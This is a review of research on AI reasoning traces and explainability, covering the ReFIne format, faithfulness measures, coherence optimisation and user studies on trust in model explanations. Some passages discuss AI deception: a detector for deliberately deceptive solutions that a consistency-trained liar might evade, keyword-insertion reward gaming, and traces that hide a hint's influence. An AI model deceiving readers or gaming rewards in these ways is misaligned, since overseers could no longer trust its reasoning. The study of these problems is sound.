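Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Format is 1 if every part appears exactly once and in order. References gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the working. Confidence is 1 − (*p* − *c*)², where *p* is the stated confidence divided by ten and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt with no stated confidence loses a point. The squared term rewards honesty because a model scores highest on average by stating 7 on problems it gets right 70% of the time.

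For example, a right answer with perfect format, all three references and a confidence of 8 earns 0.99. A wrong answer with the same format, references and confidence earns 0.59. If the model states a confidence of 2 instead, the wrong answer earns 0.74, about three quarters of the full reward. For comparison, the researchers trained "Plain" models on the same amount of data, with free-form traces and a reward for correctness alone.

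Counting keywords encourages a model to insert them at random. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested for this by having Claude Opus, a model from a different company, check whether each reference used the part it named. Claude Opus judged that 92% to 98% did.

### How much clearer, more faithful and better calibrated?

Sun, Yan and colleagues report gains of 44.0% in interpretability, 18.8% in faithfulness and 42.4% in reliability. The gain in interpretability depends heavily on the judge. QwQ-32B, a model from the same family as those tested, judged most of the readability comparisons. In one training run of the smallest model, QwQ-32B rated ReFIne's trace clearly easier to read in 62% of comparisons. The table also includes the cases where the trace was slightly easier to read, along with other judges' ratings.

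| Judge | Model size | ReFIne easier to read | Equal | Plain easier to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, one training run | 1.7 billion | 69.5% | – | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus | 1.7 billion | 32.1% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus | 8 billion | 26.3% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| People | 8 billion | 52.4% | 0.9% | 46.7% |

All the judges favour ReFIne, but only QwQ-32B does so strongly. The human result comes from about 240 judgements by online workers, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance. But the workers chose "clearly better" more often for ReFIne (26.4%) than for Plain (10.1%), which suggests that the format helps a lot on some problems. On MATH-500, one of the four tests, they preferred Plain overall.

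To test faithfulness, the researchers added a hint to each question that attributed the correct answer to an authoritative professor. They then counted how often the trace mentioned the hint on problems that a model got wrong without it and right with it. On competition mathematics, the largest ReFIne model mentioned the hint in 96% of these cases and the largest Plain model in 66%. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 86% and 82%. The format probably explains part of the gain, since it requires the model to list everything it was given, and a trace can list the hint without stating that the answer came from it.

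A second measure, called commitment faithfulness, is whether the written reasoning follows the stated facts and plan. Human raters scored it between 0.83 and 0.94 out of 1. The measure covers only coherence within an answer, because a model could write a plan and follow it in its written reasoning while something else determined its answer.

Sun, Yan and colleagues therefore also tampered with the traces. They took problems that a model had solved, multiplied every number in the restatement, facts and plan by a random factor between 2 and 5, and let the model continue from there. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 100% by 27 to 50 percentage points, so its answers often depended on those parts. The largest model's accuracy fell by only 4 to 19 points. The larger models often corrected the altered numbers to match the original question. Users would want this correction, but it also means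 that these models' answers depended less on the facts they had listed.

ReFIne's confidence estimates were much better calibrated than Plain's in mathematics, but this advantage disappeared in other subjects. On school mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for the largest ReFIne model and 71 for Plain. On tests of common sense, science and computer code, the two larger Plain models were better calibrated than the corresponding ReFIne models in all six comparisons, although one of the Plain models included confidence estimates in fewer than half of its answers about code.

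It is also unclear whether the confidence reward produced the gains in calibration. When the researchers retrained the smallest model without that reward, its calibration improved on three of the four main tests. This was a single run of a small model, so the reward may still help larger ones.

### The effect on accuracy and length

ReFIne and Plain were about equally accurate on the four main tests, with the largest gap on 2024 competition problems. For the two larger models, ReFIne's traces were generally shorter, even though they included extra parts. Sun, Yan and colleagues suggest that the structure prevents digressions.

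ReFIne was less accurate than Plain at every model size on three more difficult competition sets. For the 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the 2025 edition of one competition was 56.7% with ReFIne and 68.3% with Plain. On common-sense questions, the same models scored 80.4% with ReFIne and 83.1% with Plain.

The researchers call this a trade-off because Plain rewards only correctness. However, removing either the reference reward or the confidence reward from the smallest model's training generally lowered its accuracy slightly on the main tests, so those two rewards may not be the cause. The fixed format might be, as with the models that reasoned worse when they had to write in JSON. If so, letting the model reason freely and arranging the result into six parts afterwards might recover the accuracy, but the facts and plan would then come too late to guide the reasoning.

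The original 8-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 74.3% on the 2024 competition problems, against 67.0% for ReFIne, but ReFIne mentioned hints more often on all four tests at that size. Sun, Yan and colleagues rightly object that this comparison is an unfair test of their method, since Qwen3's makers used far more data, but it still matters to anyone choosing between the two models.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

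When its reasoning was tampered with, ReFIne's largest model looked less faithful because it corrected the errors. Other measures of faithfulness have the same problem, and training a model to improve on one can make it worse on another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far gains on one measure carry over to others.

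Four of their measures change the trace and record what happens to the probability of the original answer:

- *Early answering* cuts the trace short.
- *Adding a mistake* inserts an error into one step, and the model rewrites the rest.
- *Filler* replaces the trace with meaningless symbols.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the first part without changing its meaning, and the model rewrites the rest.

If the answer depends on the trace, the first three changes should make the original answer less likely, while paraphrasing should make no difference. A fifth measure alters the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge used in one step, then checks whether its answer changes.

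In one study, researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. Each model wrote several traces per question, which the researchers scored on a single measure. They then trained each model either to imitate the best-scoring trace or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one, and scored the trained model's traces on all the measures.

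Training on one of the four trace-changing measures improved another of the four in 96 of 144 cases. In the clearest conflict, training on adding a mistake worsened results on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that adding a mistake rewards a model for changing its answer when the trace changes, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer. A model that has learned to react to changes in general may also react to harmless rewording.

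The drug dose example shows why a high score is not always desirable. Suppose someone alters the working so that 154 × 10 equals 1,450. A model that continues from this error and recommends 1,450 milligrams scores well on the added-mistake test, because its answer depends on the trace. A model that corrects the error scores poorly, though most doctors would rather use it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues merged a Llama model trained on early answering with one trained on filler, but this did not resolve the conflict. Compared with the original model, the merged model's score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 for early answering and from 0.15 to 0.38 for filler, but its paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

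Unlearning was a better training target, improving the trace-changing measures and one further measure of faithfulness in 47 of 55 cases. None of this training seems to have reduced accuracy, which rose by an average of 6 to 8% on the science questions and hardly changed on the logic questions. The measures of faithfulness therefore conflicted mostly with one another rather than with accuracy. Sun, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to check these measures against, so a developer who reports a gain in faithfulness should name the measure.

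### Coherence as a route to accuracy

The evidence so far suggests that coherence within a single trace is a poor sign of accuracy. The case for coherence across many answers is better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why language models can become more accurate by making their own answers fit together, without anyone telling them which answers are right.

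They define the coherence of a set of answers by how probable a model finds the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

This equals the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. It is never positive, and values closer to zero mean greater coherence. Without the minus sign, it is roughly the number of bits a computer would need to store the answers if it used the model to compress them. A set of answers with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a coherence of −10 and needs about 10 bits.

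A computer cannot try every possible set of answers, so Qiu and colleagues improve one answer at a time:

1. Pick a question at random.
2. Answer it again, with all the other current questions and answers in view.
3. Put the new answer in place of the old one and repeat.

They show that debate between two copies of a model is an instance of this procedure, in which an argument for a claim and an argument against it replace the answers. Two other self-improvement methods are closely related.

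The theoretical argument for coherence begins with a set of questions, of which *N*, chosen at random, have known answers. Let *L* be the number of bits needed to store all the model's answers. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between accuracy on the *N* known cases and accuracy on the whole set is at most

√((2*L* + 1.44 + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 known cases and a *δ* of 5%, the gap is at most about 11 percentage points if the answers need 10 bits, but it may be as large as 32 points if they need 100. Coherent answers follow a simple pattern, and a simple pattern that fits the known cases is less likely to fit them by luck.

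This result means only that a coherent set of answers will be about as accurate overall as it is on the known cases. If the answers are wrong on most of the known cases, greater coherence makes it more certain that they are wrong elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a result about which model should supply the probabilities. The best guarantee comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that in practice this means a language model trained on a very large amount of text. The argument has several weak points, most of which they state themselves:

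- The definition assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.
- The guarantee concerns a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases. Another method could have a worse guarantee and do better in ordinary use.
- The method often runs without any known answers beyond those the model absorbed in training. That this works equally well is a conjecture, which they support with an informal argument.

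### What happened when they tried it

In the main experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights answered 100 school mathematics problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds. The researchers repeated this with 100 random samples of problems. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy on separate problems also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%.

The improvement did not last through the whole procedure. The best round of each run, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%, ten points above the final result. Choosing the best round afterwards exaggerates the peak, because it favours rounds that scored well by chance, and it requires the answer key. But Qiu and colleagues did observe runs that settled on a narrow set of coherent, poor answers. To reduce this, they drew half of the new answers without the revised ones in view. They also report that after many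 rounds the text sometimes became unnatural to human readers while still scoring well on automatic tests, so maximising coherence can make text less readable.

The model's developers reported 44.4% on the same benchmark under different conditions, so the procedure may have recovered ability the model already had rather than added new ability.

A second experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A small model with 0.6 billion weights assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable a group of solutions to related problems became when the small model read them together, and the honest solutions scored higher. They attribute this to the fact that a false argument has to leave out true statements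 that would expose it, which makes it fit poorly with related work. The result is encouraging because the small model could not have solved the problems itself. But the deception was requested, and a model trained to keep its lies consistent might pass the test.

### A consistent set of false answers

Philosophers have long objected that a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and entirely false. The drug dose gives a small example. Suppose the model answers four questions about the record:

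1. Is the weight in kilograms or pounds?
2. What does the patient weigh in kilograms?
3. What is the daily dose?
4. Is it above the maximum?

In this example, the model assigns a 60% probability to kilograms and 40% to pounds, and each later answer has a 90% probability of fitting the one before it. The table compares three sets of answers.

| Answers | Probability | Coherence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
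| Kilograms; 154 kg; 1,540 mg; yes | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.437 | −1.19 | 0 of 4 |
| Pounds; 70 kg; 700 mg; no | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.292 | −1.78 | 4 of 4 |
| Pounds; 70 kg; 700 mg; yes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.032 | −4.95 | 3 of 4 |

The most coherent set is wrong on every question, while the least coherent of the three is right on all but one. The contradiction in the last row reveals an error, and revising the final answer would correct it. But the same procedure would rarely correct the first row. If the model generates the unit again with "154 kg" in its context, the probability that it generates kilograms again is about 93%, since 0.6 × 0.9 is far larger than 0.4 × 0.1.

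Qiu and colleagues reply that the procedure starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned many facts. Most false but consistent sets conflict with something the model has learned and so get a low score. If the model in the example had learned that the hospital weighs patients in pounds, it might give that unit a probability of 80%. The correct set would then have a probability of 0.583 and the false one 0.146, so coherence would favour the correct set. They also argue that new observations tend to expose false systems of belief, as the idea of universal human rights exposed the incoherence of moral defences of slavery.

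This reply is convincing when a model's knowledge is relevant to the question and mostly right. It doesn't help with errors that are common in the training data, because the false answer then fits well with everything else the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues concede that it remains open whether the available signals are enough to identify the best set of answers. They also warn that accuracy can drop sharply when questions are far from anything the model has learned about.

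An observation from outside the set can show which answers are false. If a nurse weighs the patient again and enters 70 kilograms, the false answers no longer fit and the correct dose follows. Collecting traces from more models is a weaker test, since models that learned from similar text may all interpret "154" as kilograms. Pal and colleagues similarly note that their own measure, when the models share a bias towards a particular explanation, may be a poor guide to whether a trace would help people.

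## Transparency against usability in experiments with people

An explanation can be faithful, coherent and pleasant to read without helping anyone make a better decision. To test whether it helps, researchers show a model's workings to some people, hide them from others and compare what the two groups do. Bell and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but their participants saw different models as well as different displays. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept the predictions almost identical and changed the display.

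### The same predictions, with and without the workings

They asked people in the US, recruited online, to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The simpler version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version of the model used six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. It gave the same rounded prediction as the first for all but one of the test apartments. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. There were four groups of about 250 people each, one for each combination of two or eight inputs and a visible or hidden formula. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment.

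After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model worked through twelve more. She guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave her own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

- *Predicting the model:* the gap between her guess and the model's actual prediction.
- *Following the model:* the gap between her own estimate and the model's prediction on ordinary apartments. A small gap means that she followed it closely.
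- *Correcting mistakes:* the same gap on apartments where the model was badly wrong. Here a large gap is better.

The last two apartments had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives it a price of about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many people live there.

People who saw the two-input formula were better than the other groups at predicting the model's output (*p* < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 experiments). This is more encouraging than the results of Bell and colleagues, perhaps because the formula was so simple. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-input version with its workings hidden, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, people with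 a model made better estimates than people without one but worse estimates than the model alone, so they would have gained by following it more closely.

People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in their answers, but most advocates of transparency would expect the opposite. The apartment was invented, so it has no true price. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1.19 million, and people without a model came closer to the sale price than people with one. Seeing the workings made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model on this apartment, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that it made people's estimates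 less accurate.

### Overload or persuasion?

Three more experiments examined why showing people the model's workings made it harder for them to correct the larger mistake. The table gives the results for apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Did visible workings make the mistake harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes (*p* = 0.003) |
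| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US norm | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference (*p* = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's output; half the people saw a warning | Yes without the warning (*p* < 0.001); no significant difference with it |

The warning in the fourth experiment was that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It helped people correct the model. Among people who saw the warning, those who also saw the model's workings did about as well as those who did not.

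Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload, arguing that a screen full of weights and sums distracts people from the apartment itself, so they miss the three bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment before the formula appeared, and in the fourth, they knew where to look because of the warning. The first two experiments also fit this account, because people who saw all eight inputs and their weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices.

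The evidence suggests overload but doesn't prove it. The fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, whose three numbers are hardly overwhelming. The neat sum may instead have persuaded people that the price was justified, and a warning would weaken that impression too. A third possibility is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen or written down pulls their next estimate towards it. People who understood the formula had written down a high guess before giving their own estimate. But this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess.

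The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. These suggestions are based on experiments with laypeople using one kind of model on one task, and experts may behave differently. Although the visible workings hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment, they helped the researchers look for faults in the model. The researchers found the three-bathroom case by reading the formula and noticing the large weight on bathrooms.

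### Too much trust and too little

Showing how a model reached its answer can also make people less likely to follow it when it is correct. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can name, such as a bird's hooked beak, then uses them to choose a label, such as the species. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which the label was correct but some of the detected features were wrong. In one of the two groups that saw the features, each additional error multiplied the odds that a person would follow the correct label by 0.72. If 80% of people would follow the label when they saw no errors, about 74% would follow it with one error and 60% with three.

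Those people acted reasonably, because a wrong feature is normally a reason to doubt the label, and they could not tell that the model's label was still right. But an opaque model with the same labels would not have given them that reason to reject good advice.

In sleep medicine, visible explanations increased trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their trust in three ways of working. The average rating was 7.3 for an opaque AI system, 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 8.8 for a transparent AI system. The paper interprets the ratings and the participants' comments as strong signs of misplaced trust. The ratings alone can't establish this, since trusting a system more than oneself is reasonable if the system is better. One participant's comment that the explanations were "often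 conclusive" in cases of doubt is more worrying, because a convincing but wrong explanation would do most harm in those cases.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

Unlike the apartment formula, a chatbot's explanation usually consists of supporting details for its answer and may not reflect how the model produced that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such details affect people's decisions.

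Researchers gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an imaginary language model whose answers the researchers had prepared using real language models. Theta was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw all four combinations.

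The first two results columns in the table give the share of people's final answers that were correct. The last two combine these shares for a model that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time. The last column assumes that people would treat the better model's answers as they treated Theta's.

| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, model 50% accurate | Overall, model 90% accurate |
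|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | **52.6%** | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | **74.2%** |

Explanations raised people's confidence and made them more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. Sources were more useful, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

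The best display depends on how accurate the model is. On these figures, showing sources alone gives the best results if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and adding an explanation helps if it is right more often. Someone who copied the 90% accurate model would score higher than all four groups, much as the people pricing apartments would have done better by following the formula. But the questions exaggerate the advantage of copying, because Kim and colleagues chose ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and participants found many of the wrong answers more believable than the right ones.

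Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long per question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The links were real and relevant, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources. Citations can also mislead, as they seem to have done with the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

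### When a contradiction is useful

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations did not, so their accuracy was 30.3% and 16.7% respectively.

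This comparison involves only three questions, which may have been easier. Still, it shows a conflict between coherence and appropriate reliance. If a developer trains a model to remove contradictions from its explanations without improving its answers, the text becomes more coherent, but readers lose a warning that the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would keep the warning. However, most people agreed with the wrong answer even when the contradictions were visible.

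### Arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a randomised study of people who could not easily work out the answers themselves. The study divided 125 high school graduates into five groups and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement of an answer.

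| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Seeing both sides lets readers compare them, and they may notice that one is weak.

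Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The trace group judged as many answers correctly as the two-sided group. Compared with the group given no explanation, it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the summary group accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. Two-sided explanations look promising, but the order could easily change in a larger study.

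### Why asking people is not enough

Several experiments suggest that asking people whether an explanation helped them would give misleading answers, though it would be much easier than testing their decisions.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, showed 99 people news headlines that language models had suggested, with various kinds of explanation. Some of the explanations were deliberately false. When people rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they preferred those with explanations and placed the false explanations lower. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide to everyday use. (The headlines had no correct answer, so the study could not test whether trust was deserved.)

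In the exam study, people rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the model's answer 83.0% of the time and the trace only 56.5% of the time, although a different model wrote the argument after the answer was complete. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer in 86.7% of cases and judged it correctly in 55.8%, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Confusing traces often came with wrong answers, so confusion was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

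Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar mismatch with programs that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained each program to pursue one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify a program's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

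| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its future rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced it | 22.5% |

People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the description of the next action, greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy. A developer who used a questionnaire to choose among these explanations could easily pick one with which people did no better than guessing.

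### Explanations that helped

Some explanations do work, such as the video in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. It showed people what the program did over time, which is closely related to its goal. The highlighted image covered only a single decision, and people often drew the wrong conclusion from it.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger example, a system that answers questions about scanned documents, such as the name of the university on a letter. The system first marks the parts of the page relevant to the question, then draws a box where it expects the answer to be. In the main version, the last step reads the answer from the box alone, with the rest of the page cut out, so the box is a faithful explanation in an important respect.

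Seventeen people evaluated 204 examples and correctly identified 88% of the system's right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. In another task, they saw only the explanation and tried to answer the question themselves. They found the correct answer in 88% of cases where the system had been right, but in only 15% of cases where it had been wrong. The low second figure helps users, because when the system has selected the wrong area, the answer usually isn't in the box, and a person can see that.

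This study was small and had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the boxes improved people's judgement. It does suggest why this explanation worked better than the formula or the one-sided argument. Someone with the page can check the box in seconds without knowing how the system works. The price of an apartment or the answer to a hard physics problem is much harder to check, as was the mathematics that people had 45 seconds to judge in the study by Kirchner and colleagues.

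An explanation can also help by conveying how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the model's and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less reliably. Both gaps narrowed for all three language models when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. They did this using results they had already collected, so the method still needs testing in a working system. It also works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

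### Measuring the person and the model together

Two kinds of measure try to combine the model's performance with people's behaviour.

The first is a trust coefficient that Schmidt and Biessmann proposed. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, give it as

trust coefficient = information shared by the person's decisions and the model's predictions ÷ information shared by the person's decisions and the true answers

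"Information shared" here is mutual information, which is how much knowing one set of answers reduces uncertainty about the other. Take yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common and errors are spread evenly. If two sets of answers agree on a fraction *a* of the questions, they share

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits per question.

This is 1 bit for complete agreement, 0.53 for 90%, 0.28 for 80%, 0.12 for 70% and 0 for 50%, which is no better than chance.

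If a nurse's decisions match the model's predictions 90% of the time and the truth 80% of the time, her coefficient is 0.53 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.9. Mamun and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as over-reliance and a value below 1 as scepticism. If she matched the model 70% of the time and the truth 80% of the time, her coefficient would be about 0.4.

The coefficient is easy to calculate from records of decisions, but it can mislead in at least three ways. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and copies a 90% accurate model also scores about 1.9, although copying is the best she can do. A value of 1 need not be good either, since a person who agrees with the model 60% of the time and is correct 60% of the time gets it. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a person who always did the opposite of what the model advised would share a full bit with it, the same as a person who always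 followed its advice.

Palod and colleagues use the second measure, a confusion matrix. This table avoids these problems by keeping separate counts of answers according to whether each was right and whether the person trusted it. The example below compares two invented models on 100 answers each. Model G is right 90 times and model H 80 times.

| | G: trusted | G: rejected | H: trusted | H: rejected |
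|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 5 | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

Users make the right choice about whether to trust G in 86 cases, trusting 85 correct answers and rejecting 1 wrong one. For H they do so in 93 cases, trusting 76 correct answers and rejecting 17 wrong ones. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of trusted answers that are wrong, which is 9 out of 94 (9.6%) for G and 3 out of 79 (3.8%) for H. Like the models in Fazelpour's argument, H is less accurate but easier for users to judge.

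Whether H leads to better decisions depends on what people do after rejecting an answer. If they refer the question to a specialist who is always right, they make nine wrong decisions with G and three with H, even though G is more accurate. But they also make 21 referrals with H and only six with G. Avoiding six errors therefore takes 15 extra referrals, so H is the better choice if a wrong decision is more than two and a half times as bad as a referral. If rejected questions go unanswered, users end up with 85 correct answers with G and only 76 with H.

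The document system involves a similar choice, with real figures. On the larger of two test collections, it answered 61% of questions correctly, while an ordinary opaque model answered 80%. The opaque model divided each page into eight times as many pieces, so transparency may not account for the whole gap. If people judged the system's answers on this collection as accurately as the 17 participants did, then out of 100 questions they would accept about 54 right answers and three or four wrong ones, and have to look up the other 43 themselves. Someone who accepted everything from the opaque model would get 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with no indication of which were which. Indrehus and colleagues did not test how well people spot the opaque model's errors, so the comparison is incomplete. An auditor who must not miss a wrong figure might still prefer the transparent system, while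 someone searching old letters out of curiosity would probably not want to look up 43 answers themselves.

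## What users ask for and what developers report

An auditor and a hobbyist may want different things from the same document system. Anyone choosing a system for other people has to find out what those people need and whether the developer has published evidence about it. Interviews with professionals partly show what users need, and public summaries of medical devices partly show what developers publish. These sources come mostly from different industries, so they can't show whether developers have met the needs of any one group.

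### Conditions for using AI in finance

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who use, build or oversee AI in finance. Ten worked at ordinary banks, two at development banks, five at companies that sell AI, and three at consultancies or an electronic money company. The interviews took place between April and November 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

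Interviewees ranked five considerations: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with laws and internal rules, cost, and speed. They then explained their order and described when they would change it. Evite and colleagues used the ranking only to get people talking and calculated no statistics from it. This was sensible because they recruited the interviewees through contacts and social media, and most worked in Europe.

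The researchers conclude that accuracy and compliance are "hygiene factors", conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers its other qualities. A bank executive said that a client who got an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again. An analyst pointed out that her institution is liable to the regulator for a system's errors. A specialist who certifies AI systems said that a financial system without explainability would not get approval, so compliance already requires some transparency.

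Compliance requirements vary by country. Two employees of one bank said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes in decision-making, though Evite and colleagues don't cite a specific rule. By contrast, a developer described a project in Asia where his team used an opaque model to pre-approve customers for credit, based partly on how often they logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. The bank's credit card base grew by 40%.

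The rankings are hard to interpret. One project manager put compliance first because the bank had to comply anyway. A colleague at the same bank put it last because her prototype already limited the information it gave out. Their rankings suggest that they disagreed, although both regarded compliance as settled. Another interviewee treated accuracy as secondary, considering it a "solved problem" because the models his bank could use were so stable. A low rank can therefore mean that every available system meets a condition, which a survey that counted only the ranks would not show.

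### Two meanings of accuracy

Interviewees meant different things by "accuracy" for different kinds of model. For a classical model, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will default, they meant that its predictions match what happens. Banks count false alarms and misses and watch for changes over time. One bank checks its models every quarter, partly with R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for.

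For a language model that answers staff questions from internal documents, they used "accuracy" to mean that the answer comes from the source. This is closer to coherence with a document than to truth. Suppose a bank raises its transfer limit from €5,000 to €10,000 but doesn't update its handbook. An assistant that answers "€5,000" is accurate in this sense but misinforms the employee. A bank that requires "95% accuracy" from both kinds of model is therefore setting two different requirements.

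### What they want from explanations

The interviewees wanted explanations in plain language that suited their jobs. One developer recalled showing a business team SHAP charts of how much each input had contributed to an output. The team could not understand the charts because they were used to regression coefficients, which show how much the prediction changes when an input rises by one unit. He eventually sorted the inputs by hand into "linear", "inverse" and "complex" relationships.

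The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. In one company's system, a customer might learn only that the answer is no because the balance is too low, while an auditor tracing the decision back through earlier steps gets a more technical explanation.

Some companies now use language models to turn SHAP values into sentences. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the added step can introduce errors, and one interviewee said the text needs constant manual checking. "Ease of understanding" in this study is therefore closer to plausibility and usability than to faithfulness. The interviews also record only what people say they want, and experiments on reliance have found that explanations people like don't always help them make better decisions.

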